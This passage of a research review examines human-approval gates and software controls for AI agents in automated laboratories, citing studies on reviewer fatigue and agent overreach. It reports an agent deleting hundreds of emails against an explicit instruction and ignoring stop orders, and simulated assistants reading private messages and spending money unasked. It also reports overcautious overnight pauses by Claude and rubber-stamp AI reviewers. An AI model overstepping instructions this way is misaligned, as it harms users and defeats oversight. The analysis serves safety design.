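In a small trial, the researchers changed the program to preserve the arbiter's decisions to stop, but kept the same models and instructions. Across the ten cases that both versions completed, unsupported approvals fell from three out of six to one, while unnecessary holds rose from one out of four to three. The trial is far too small to give reliable rates, but it shows that a few lines of ordinary code can determine how cautious a committee of models is.

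The same choice arises when a review never finishes. The committee returned no answer in 16 of the 102 cases, mostly because calls to the models failed. A gate that treated a missing answer as approval would have let all 16 plans through.

### Letting a documented failure stand

To keep objections from being lost, ChemTriage doesn't let a later stage overturn a documented failure on an explicit success criterion. If Terra marks such a criterion unresolved or contradicted, the review ends before Sol can overrule it, and the plan goes to a person or back to its author. The rule covers only explicit criteria, so Sol can still dismiss a doubt that Terra alone has raised about a constraint or an implied goal.

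Of the 99 cases that Terra screened, 62 ended at this first stage, 51 of them correctly. Under the rule, none of the other 11 could be an unsupported approval. At least nine were unnecessary holds, which Sol could not correct. Accepting unnecessary holds to avoid unsupported approvals at this stage is sensible if a bad run could injure someone, but a poor trade for a cheap reaction in a tiny well.

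Sol's second review of the remaining 37 cases made little difference to accuracy, because it corrected five answers but made four correct ones wrong. It cut unsupported approvals from eight to five but added two unnecessary holds. Most of the benefit may come from the ledger itself. On 30 development cases, Sol's score rose from 25 to 29 when it had to fill in a ledger, and Terra also scored 29 with a ledger and no help from Sol. The researchers didn't run Sol with a ledger and no second stage on the main 102 cases, so the size of the ledger's effect there is uncertain.

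The ledger workflow also has a weakness, because it can approve a plan after one review instead of the intended two. In the missing-concentration case, Terra failed to return a usable ledger, so ChemTriage relied on Sol alone and approved the plan. A stricter system would rerun the first stage, or escalate if it kept failing.

### How far to trust the scores

Nobody ran any of the 102 plans. The scores measure agreement with chemists' answers about written records, which the researchers constructed for the test. Real batch logs are messier and may have several gaps at once. A simple word-counting program given only the decisive record could predict the correct answer in 92 of the 102 cases, so the wording strongly hinted at the correct answer. When the researchers reworded 36 of the records without changing the facts, ChemTriage's score changed by only 2.8 points. That is reassuring, but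 the word-counting program still did well on the reworded records.

The correct answers were hard to establish. A chemist on the team re-examined the five publications behind ChemTriage's unsupported approvals, and two of them needed corrections. ChemTriage still outperformed the single model when those two were left out. Some "unnecessary" holds may also have been useful. In one case, a model held a plan because nobody had verified how full a sealed vessel could safely be.

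A model can also answer the same case inconsistently. In a separate set of 64 cases about quantities, seven received different answers across three identical runs, even with the models' randomness set to zero. An agent that could resubmit a held plan until it passed would eventually exploit this inconsistency, so a gate should record every attempt and keep the first hold in force until a person clears it.

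The test covers feasibility and accident hazards. A laboratory must screen separately for misuse, because a plan to make a poison could have flawless records.

### Finding faults in the plan itself

ChemTriage checks whether the laboratory can carry out the plan as written, but the plan itself may be faulty. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find and repair faults in biology protocols. They introduced one fault into each of 2,000 protocols by changing a value or reagent, deleting a critical step, making two steps inconsistent, or replacing an exact instruction with a vague one such as "add an appropriate amount".

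| Fault | GPT-5.6 Sol: type of fault identified | GPT-5.6 Sol: quality of repair (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value or reagent | 72.6% | 52.6 |
| Deleted step | 79.6% | 39.0 |
| Inconsistent steps | 48.4% | 55.3 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2% | 26.8 |

Sol identified most deleted steps but was poor at restoring them, and it was worst at repairing vague instructions. These are hard to repair when the protocol doesn't give the exact amount. If a model fills in a plausible number, the reviewer can no longer see that the amount was missing. When the evidence can't settle a scientific ambiguity, LabCompiler, the researchers' system, leaves it for a person to clarify. It also records each change with the evidence for it, so a reviewer can see what the software altered. Its best version identified 64.2% of the vague instructions, but its repairs scored only 35.3. The researchers haven't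 yet validated LabCompiler with physical experiments.

A model can do better when it has explicit rules to apply. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AEGIS* on 24 programs for a liquid-handling robot. They planted an error in 13 of the programs, such as reusing a pipette tip in a way that contaminates a control sample. They also wrote 22 rules about good practice, then compared fixed pattern-matching based on those rules with five language models, each tested with and without the rules.

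Pattern-matching missed five of the 13 planted errors, most of which required following the code's logic from one part to another. The models caught all 13 with or without the rules. Without the rules, each model also raised three to eight false alarms on the nine sound programs, compared with one to three with the rules. The researchers summarised the results with the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect reviewer. Pattern-matching scored 0.74, the models alone 0.79 to 0.91, and the models with the rules 0.91 to 0.97.

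The model and the fixed rules worked better together than either did alone, and adding the rules helped at least as much as adding the model. The test was small, though, and every planted error broke a rule on the list, so it can't show how the system would handle a mistake that no rule covers. The test also involved moving liquids between wells, which is a much narrower problem than judging a synthesis.

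### Checking results before release

The same questions arise at the end of a workflow, when someone must decide which results others may use. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin tested gates on two computational workflows in *Structure Before Intelligence* (October 2026). One summarised a published table of genetic analysis results, and the other modelled an epidemic. In each workflow, two branches shared a first step and each ended in its own result.

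The researchers ran 60 test cases with 120 results. Some cases were clean, and others contained a silent error, an outdated input, a fault in the shared step or a late correction. Faults affected 55 of the results. The policies in the table all ran on the same cases with the same mandatory checks, but differed in when they ran additional checks and how they handled failures.

| Policy | Valid results released, out of 120 | Invalid results released | Average cost, in the study's units |
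|---|---|---|---|
| Run every check and stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run every check and stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Repair failures by fixed rules, with extra checks only on a warning sign | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
| As above, but run the extra checks on every candidate result | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Choose extra checks by estimated risk, including the history of the inputs | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |

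The third policy ran extra checks only when a measured error reached half the permitted limit. The planted faults never pushed the error that high, so every result went out with the mandatory checks alone, and 37 invalid results were released. Running the extra checks every time prevented all the invalid releases and also raised the number of valid ones, because the system could repair the faults it found.

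Using risk estimates to decide where to run extra checks required 31% fewer of them than checking everything. However, when the researchers placed about the same number of checks at random, only three invalid results got through, too few to show that using risk estimates worked better than chance.

Acharya and colleagues also added language models that proposed repairs and reviewed results before release. The models did not measurably improve on the fixed policies. This was almost inevitable for the reviewers, because the software called a reviewer only when a result had no unresolved problem on record, and the reviewer was instructed to approve exactly such results. The three main models approved all 846 candidates they reviewed, including 132 invalid ones. The study is therefore good evidence that a badly placed AI reviewer adds nothing, but it did not test whether one with real power to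 object would help.

With an earlier version of its instructions, the reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever the optional checks had not run, so under the fixed-rule policy the system released nothing in a pilot test. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the reviewer approved everything. Yet "uncertain" was arguably the right answer, since running those checks eliminated the invalid releases. A better design would have let the reviewer order the missing check.

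### What the person who signs gets from a pre-review

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 plans, 900 are fully supported, 80 lack a necessary fact and 20 conflict with the records. At the rates in its test, ChemTriage would approve about 357 of these plans, including about 13 that are unsupported. It would hold the other 643, although 556 of them are fully supported. A laboratory that ran the approved plans without human sign-off would avoid about a third of its reviews, but one in 28 of those plans would have an unnoticed gap or conflict.

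Such a pre-review is therefore more useful for preparing a person's decision than for replacing it. The ledger lets a chemist go straight to the record behind each requirement. An escalation can identify the missing fact, but with so many needless escalations, a busy reviewer may start to approve them without checking. Rejections deserve the most attention because ChemTriage wrongly rejected none of the 67 supported or unresolved plans it completed. By the 3/n rule of thumb, its true rate of false rejections is probably below 4.5%.

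Adding another model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. ChemTriage and the single model were both wrong on 19 cases, and they gave the same wrong answer on 18 of them. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but the study used only one family. A model that reads records also can't verify that they are true, so if someone mislabels a bottle, the ledger will link the requirement to a false record.

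A chemist with limited time to review a plan before signing it should start with the measurements and certificates. Of the 11 kinds of requirement that Zhang and colleagues examined, only those concerning analysis, monitoring and records had a noticeably higher error rate than the rest. For each measurement or certificate, the chemist can check whether the record gives the measured value for this batch or only shows that the laboratory owns the instrument.

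## How are gates enforced in an automated laboratory?

A chemist's decision to put a plan on hold protects a laboratory only if the machines can't run the plan anyway. The laboratory can either instruct the agent to ask for approval first or build the workflow so that the agent's commands can't reach a machine until a person has approved them.

### Telling the agent to ask

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI system LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that scientists should add a sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Cong would let agents carry out routine work while scientists set objectives and constraints, govern risks and interpret results. The sentence takes seconds to add and works with any equipment, and a capable model will usually follow it.

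In February 2026 an agent disobeyed a similar instruction from Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Yue was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, and had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her real one, it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots of the instant messages in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

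Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the full inbox was too large for the instructions Yue had used in her test, and mentions "compaction effects". When a conversation grows too long for the model to read in full, the agent's software compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. Dataconomy likewise attributes the deletions to a technical process that removed Yue's safety constraints.

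If compaction was the cause, weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were almost no evidence of how the agent would behave on a large one, because the test conversations never grew long enough for compaction to drop the instruction. Laboratory campaigns also produce long conversations. Yue sent her order to stop to the same agent that was already ignoring her first instruction. A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation, by acting on the software that runs the agent or on the machines.

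### Separating proposals from permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses Yue's case to argue that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Designers can enforce one by letting the agent propose actions but not execute them. The agent has no password or network connection that an instrument accepts. A separate program has that access, and it sends a command only when it finds an approval that a reviewer has recorded under their own login. If the agent forgets its instructions, it may make requests it shouldn't, but the program refuses them.

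Such a program could enforce Cong's sentence directly if the protocol is a list of permitted actions that software can read. The program would refer any action not on the list to a person. However, it would allow a dangerous step that the protocol includes, so someone must approve the protocol as well.

Yan built a program of this kind for everyday tools such as email and payments. It intercepts each tool call and forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. A language model first sorts the available tools by what they can do, such as deleting or spending, and the user's rules for each category determine the response. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest one. If no rule applies, or the model fails or reports low confidence, the program asks the user. A call can still get through wrongly if the model misclassifies a tool with high confidence. On 100 tools the model had not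 seen before, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, it agreed with people about the main type of action 90% of the time.

Yan's program labels a tool by what it can do in general and doesn't check the values in a particular call. This would be a serious gap in a chemistry laboratory, where commands to set a heater to 30 °C and to 300 °C would get the same label. A laboratory version would also need deterministic checks on the values.

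Some laboratory software already requires confirmation, but this differs from human approval. According to watlowlib's *Safety*, a documentation page for a program that controls heaters and ovens, users can read temperatures freely, but the program rejects any command to change a setting unless the command includes a confirmation flag. It checks for the flag before sending anything to the device. The flag helps prevent accidental changes by a human programmer, but an agent that writes the command can add the flag itself, so the flag doesn't show that any person agreed.

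### The Toronto system in use

In Liu and colleagues' dye screen in Toronto, the agent could choose which well to measure next but could not operate the measuring instrument directly.

People had two main controls. The approval card set the campaign's limits once, at the start. A separate switch allowed the agent to act, and a researcher could turn it off at any time to block any further actions that would change anything. Having both lets a chemist approve a plan on Friday and leave the switch off until someone is in the laboratory on Monday.

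Each request to use the instrument then went through checks in three programs:

1. The agent process, which runs the agent on the laboratory's server, checked that the switch was on, that nobody had pressed the emergency stop, and that the request fitted the approved limits and measurement method.
2. The backend, which manages the records, checked that the sample existed and belonged to a project the user could access. It created a measurement record before the request joined the queue.
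3. The instrument service, on the computer beside the instrument, checked that nobody else was using the instrument, that the method was on an approved list and that the queue had room.

During the campaign the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls.

| Reason | Requests | Program that stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on execution | 1 | Agent process |
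| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent kept repeating an identical request | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument service |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument service |

Each refusal included a reason, and the agent had instructions to use it to correct the request. For example, when execution was off, the agent posted the request in the shared workspace for the researcher to review.

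Only the first refusal in the table enforced a person's authority. The other 11 prevented duplicates, loops and collisions, which would have wasted instrument time. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded its limit on injections (the individual measurements that the instrument makes), so the campaign didn't test whether the software would block either.

The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. None of the 12 refusals came during this period, as all were in the first 52 minutes of the campaign. The period is therefore good evidence that the agent could work within its limits for a night, but weak evidence of how the software would respond to an agent that exceeded them.

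When the switch was on, the agent could also submit single injections without an approved campaign. It submitted 11 before the researcher approved the campaign's limits, and none counted towards the limit. This may be convenient for setting up a method, but the switch alone should not be enough to start a run in a laboratory with more dangerous equipment.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's record without a new approval. The researcher was entitled to make the change, and it did no harm because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But it shows that even limits the agent can't change are only as secure as the database that stores them.

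Raising an agent's injection limit may also change how it searches. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent chose wells and received existing measurements for them. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. When it had 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran only one campaign with that limit, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who approves a higher limit is also approving a different way of searching.

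Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the physical campaign. The ordinary button cancels the agent's current turn but lets an injection already under way finish. The simulator runs the same checks as the real system, so a laboratory could use it to practise emergency stops and send requests that break the limits without risking a sample.

The results provide little evidence about dangerous chemistry, because the checks don't assess hazards and people had already stopped the reactions before the agent took over. The agent could not have started a reaction; at worst, its mistakes could have wasted samples and instrument time.

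### Limits on the laboratory's physical state

The Toronto software checks whether a request is on the approved list, not what is happening inside a vessel when the request arrives. Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SDL*, propose limits that depend on the state of the laboratory, which they represent as a list of numbers, *x*, such as temperatures, pressures and the positions of robot arms. For each hazard, engineers define a function h(x) that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative when it is unsafe. If a vessel must stay below 80 °C and its temperature is T, the function could be

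h = 80 − T

Waiting until h reaches zero would be too late, because a vessel can keep warming after its heater turns off. The proposed controller therefore limits how quickly the system can approach the boundary:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that engineers choose. In the example, the rule lets the temperature rise by at most γ(80 − T) degrees a minute. The controller passes the agent's command unchanged if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does. Formally, it chooses the permitted command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², where u_AI is the agent's command.

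Suppose that γ is 0.1 per minute and the agent asks for heating at 1.5 °C a minute throughout.

| Vessel temperature | Fastest rise allowed, per minute | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 4 °C | Passes the command |
| 60 °C | 2 °C | Passes the command |
| 70 °C | 1 °C | Cuts the heating to 1 °C a minute |
| 75 °C | 0.5 °C | Cuts the heating to 0.5 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | Stops the heating |

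The table assumes that only the heater warms the vessel. If the reaction also adds 1 °C a minute at 75 °C, the controller has to cool the vessel by at least 0.5 °C a minute, even though the agent requested heating. If the cooler can lower the temperature by only 0.3 °C a minute, no command satisfies the rule and the guarantee fails. Engineers must therefore set limits that the equipment can always maintain, which requires reliable sensors and a good estimate of the reaction's heat.

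When the controller changes a command, the laboratory runs something the reviewer didn't approve. Heating a mixture more slowly, for example, may keep the vessel safe but give a different product. The controller makes the smallest change to the command, even though a larger one might affect the chemistry less. The software should therefore record every change and escalate to a person if the experiment leaves the approved range.

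### Simulating and testing before acting

*Safe-SDL* also proposes a fixed procedure for every physical operation. It borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all:

1. **Create.** The agent requests a change, and the software logs the request and the agent's reasons.
2. **Read.** The software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
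3. **Undergo.** A simulation runs the whole operation, because a vessel can overheat on the way to a safe final temperature.
4. **Test.** The software checks the simulated run against the limits.
5. **Do.** The machines carry out the operation, and stop if the readings depart too far from the simulation.
6. **Confirm.** The software checks that the result matches the request, then releases the equipment.

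In the paper's main example, an agent issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests adding the catalyst more slowly. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this command passes the check.

The procedure in this example has no step for human approval. Human involvement depends on the system's level of autonomy, which ranges from manual control at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 1 a person approves each step, while at level 3 the agent works within fixed limits and a person stands by. If an incident occurs or a limit is broken, the system automatically drops to a lower level, which could restore gates that the laboratory had removed.

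A laboratory could add an approval gate after the test, when the reviewer can see the predicted temperature curve. Keeping the equipment reserved during the review would block other users, so it would be better to release it and repeat the reading, simulation and test after approval.

The simulation is least reliable for unfamiliar reactions, which are also the ones where a reviewer most needs help. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions until someone has measured how such a reaction behaves. The final check can also miss errors. In one automated synthesis described in the paper, an unexpected by-product had the same mass as the intended molecule, so the mass measurement could not distinguish them. The system continued and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

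Most of *Safe-SDL* is still a proposal. The paper reports no measurements of its own and leaves deployment results to later versions. It presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention in work on a laboratory platform called UniLabOS, but doesn't name the reaction or give a temperature record from the vessel. It defines useful measures, such as the share of safe operations that the software wrongly flags, but gives no values for them. It also cites language models' poor scores on laboratory safety tests, which are a good reason to want such protections but aren't evidence that the proposed ones work.

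Some parts of the *Safe-SDL* proposal already exist elsewhere. Its controller uses mathematics from earlier control theory. *Safe-SDL* also describes Osprey, a system that requires a person to approve a plan before any hardware acts on it. The Toronto campaign tested simpler protections than *Safe-SDL* proposes, but on a real instrument.

### Does Anthropic's hardware standard provide for approvals?

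In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Makers of liquid handlers and robot arms are adding support for it, so its design could affect many laboratories. MHS turns a device's controls into simple commands to read or write a value. It also gives the agent a generated reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the software will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles.

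Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an approval step. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight and promises more safety evaluations during the preview. The full standard may include approvals, but noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an article about the first trials, reports that Anthropic had not published the specification as of 29 August.

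In one trial, QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, let Claude experiment overnight with ways to restore a laser to its correct frequency. Claude often stopped for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. But the pauses depended on Claude's judgement, just as Yue's protection had depended on OpenClaw's, and a different model might not have stopped.

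In a trial at Genentech, Claude was tuning a liquid handler when bubbles caused an error. It retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles, until a person explained the problem. Limits on individual settings would not have been enough to prevent this, because each retry could have been within the permitted range. The Toronto check for repeated requests would also have missed the problem, because it only detects identical requests. A rule that calls a person after two failures in the same well would have caught it.

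Laboratories can add their own gate to MHS by letting agents read freely but requiring approval before they write. *HMI Considerations in Safety Systems*, a manual from the industrial controller maker Rockwell Automation, similarly leaves reading unrestricted but recommends that only authorised, specially trained operators write safety data. Agents can operate MHS devices through a standard connection for AI tools, typed commands or code files. The gate has to cover all three, so it belongs in the driver or in the program that holds access to the instruments.

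An agent can also write a script that the devices run without it, so a reviewer can read, test and approve that exact script. QuEra's final script restored the laser in 695 of 700 tests without an agent, but Claude developed it through hundreds of unattended trials on the real laser. With a reactive mixture, such trials could be dangerous, so approving only the finished script would be too late.

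### What the software should check before a run

These systems suggest several requirements for a gate that approves a plan in the afternoon and starts it the next morning.

Approval should apply to one exact version of the plan. Software can calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character of a file changes, and store it with the reviewer's signature. Just before the run, the software calculates the fingerprint again and blocks the run if the two differ. The fingerprint must cover everything that determines what the machines will do, including the instructions, instrument settings, bottle positions and limits. If the agent corrects a typing error after the signature, the corrected plan needs a new approval, though the reviewer may need only a minute to check the changed line.

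An approval should also expire. The deadline should depend on which of the facts the reviewer relied on will go out of date first. If a stock solution keeps for eight hours, for example, a 24-hour approval is too long. Events such as a change of bottle, a failed calibration or a new version of the agent's model should cancel the approval immediately. An approval for one run should end when that run starts, because a repeated request could otherwise start a second run. The duplicate requests in Toronto suggest that agents do make this mistake.

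Laboratory conditions can change while an approval is still valid. For example, someone may move a plate after the reviewer has looked. The software should therefore check the conditions again immediately before the run, with the equipment reserved so that nobody can change it in between. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested this kind of check with MHS by deliberately creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and included no chemical faults. For a reaction, the software should also confirm that the bottles match the plan and that the cooling and stirring work.

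People will need to change approved plans, and if the interface doesn't let them, they will find another way, as happened in Toronto. An amendment screen could show the old and new limits side by side and ask for a new signature. The software could accept some changes without a new signature, such as removing wells from the list, because they only reduce what the agent may do. But lowering a number isn't always safer. A lower stirring speed or coolant flow can make a reaction more dangerous. The database should accept changes to the limits only from the approval software. If an administrator has to edit the record directly in an emergency, the campaign should pause until an authorised person approves the new limits.

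The easiest way to make waiting safe is to put gates where the material is stable. In Toronto, for example, a delayed measurement was unlikely to do much harm. If a gate has to interrupt a live reaction, the approval should also cover the commands for the holding state and the shutdown. Otherwise, software that blocks every unapproved command might block the one that turns on the cooling.

The plan should also specify what happens if nobody answers. Suppose chemists have shown that a mixture is stable for two hours in its holding state, and that shutting the reaction down takes 20 minutes. The software could alert the reviewer at once and a deputy after 30 minutes, then begin the shutdown after 90 minutes and finish with ten minutes to spare. An agent that keeps waiting for an answer, as Claude did overnight at QuEra, would let the two hours run out.

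The laboratory also needs a log of requests, refusals, approvals and changes. The Toronto system records every tool call with its result, and the agent can't delete records or alter its own history. *Safe-SDL* proposes signing the entries cryptographically and storing them in a form that nobody can edit. The log should cover people as well as agents, so that an investigator can later see who raised a limit, when, and whether anyone approved it. Liu and colleagues list a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work.

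## Do human reviewers stop the steps they should?

No published study appears to have measured how often chemists stop an agent's unsafe or mistaken steps, or how often they hold up sound ones. Zhang and colleagues came close with 102 synthesis plans, but they tested language models and used chemists only to check the answers. In the Toronto dye screen, Liu and colleagues ran one physical campaign with one set of approved limits, far too little to give an error rate. The best evidence comes from studies of people who supervised everyday assistants, reviewed computer code or prescribed drugs. It is more useful for predicting what kinds of mistakes chemists might make than how often they would make them.

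### Approving everyday actions

In August 2026 Yan tested how well people supervise an agent that does more than they asked. Each of the 113 participants, all US adults who did not work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven overreached, for example by reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

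Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval of each action (34 people).** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** A language model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories ran automatically.

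| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting any rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

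Even people who reviewed each action individually approved two in five of the overreaching ones. They most often approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Many users would welcome such a call, so it may be unfair to count approving it as a mistake. But they also approved 66 of 204 requests (32%) for the other six actions.

Haste is a more plausible explanation than approval fatigue. The participants made only 18 decisions, spent about eight seconds on each, and had no real money or data at stake. They may also have judged whether an action seemed useful instead of whether they had asked for it. A chemist could easily do the same when an agent proposes an extra purification or a spare batch. An approval screen could help by marking every step that was not in the plan the chemist originally approved.

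Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that stopped the least overreach, so a laboratory can't judge a gate by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

### Why "ask me" rules did not help

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 overreaching actions to the participants for approval during the day, and they approved 133 (66.8%). The "never" rules blocked another 31 actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 run.

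People who postponed the decision approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than people who reviewed every action. Part of the difference could arise because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and were not asked. But this can't explain all of it. Even if participants had refused all 46 actions that never reached them as requests, their approval rate would have been 54%, still well above the other group's 40%.

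The experiment can't show why they were more willing. Perhaps, having written the rules, they assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check. If so, a laboratory that puts a human gate after several software checks could have the same problem.

People also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants what an assistant should do in some example cases. Later, 56 of the overreaching requests matched an example to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any acceptable action. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what requests would come up and wanted to be able to decide later.

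This evidence is limited because it comes from one short simulation, the three designs differed in several ways at once, and Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. However, among the 94 usable participants from before that addition, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

The practical lesson for laboratories is to settle decisions in the rules themselves. Software can enforce "never exceed the approved temperature", while "ask before exceeding the approved temperature" leaves the decision to someone who may be in a hurry. Yan suggests that software could also learn narrower rules from repeated decisions and present them to the user for confirmation. Yan also suggests a short countdown, after which a reversible action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This fail-open design may be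 fine for moving a computer file but is unsuitable for adding a reagent.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Longer sessions might make reviewers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, C, and then tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number n is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

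Each review beyond C lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review 25, but the chance falls to 60% at review 45 and 20% from review 65 onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying a program. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block, and these counted as dangerous. Software scored each action's risk and escalated actions that scored above a threshold. A dangerous action could therefore get through if the software failed to escalate it or the reviewer missed it.

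| Capacity, C | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer receives 60 requests after reliability has fallen to its minimum if every action is escalated. If 64% of the actions (80 requests) are escalated, the reviewer receives 15 at that stage.

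Sending fewer requests helps only if the software leaves out mostly safe actions. If it chose the 80 requests at random and dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the 36% of dangerous actions that it didn't escalate would all get through. The reviewer would miss about 36% of the rest, so about 59% would get through altogether. If the reviewer saw everything, the same formula gives about 52%. A laboratory with a poor trigger could therefore become less safe by cutting reviews.

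Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of real reviewers. The finding that too much review can be harmful follows from that assumption, so the simulation can't confirm it. The labels are also one person's judgements about software commands, and none came from chemists. When a language model relabelled the 125 actions in the roles of different reviewers, it labelled 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one.

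The formula also doesn't account for rest. If a night's sleep restores full attention, a chemist who reviews ten plans a day might never tire as the formula predicts. On the other hand, it assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Yan's participants were not. The model gives a laboratory good reason to measure how its own reviewers perform over a day, but it doesn't justify a limit of 25 reviews.

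### Does scrutiny fall in practice?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents in real software projects. From the first half of each person's record to the second, the overall share of changes approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share sent back for more work fell by about half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

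The changes did not get smaller over the period, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That is weak evidence, since better code would also need fewer comments. The study did not measure the agents' code quality over time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

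Researchers have studied a similar problem in medicine for longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to more than a million computer reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

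However, the clinicians' overall workload had no measurable effect on whether they accepted reminders. Acceptance also didn't steadily decline after a new reminder was introduced, except perhaps for one about flu vaccination, where the season probably explains the drop. These results are evidence against the idea that every request wears the reviewer down a little more. They fit better with clinicians learning that many reminders aren't worth reading. When misuse is rare, nearly all of a gate's flags will be false alarms, and a chemist reviewing them could learn the same lesson.

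Overriding a warning isn't always a mistake, though. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), as the warning recommended, so many of them had apparently read it. Similarly, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a laboratory's reviewers have stopped paying attention.

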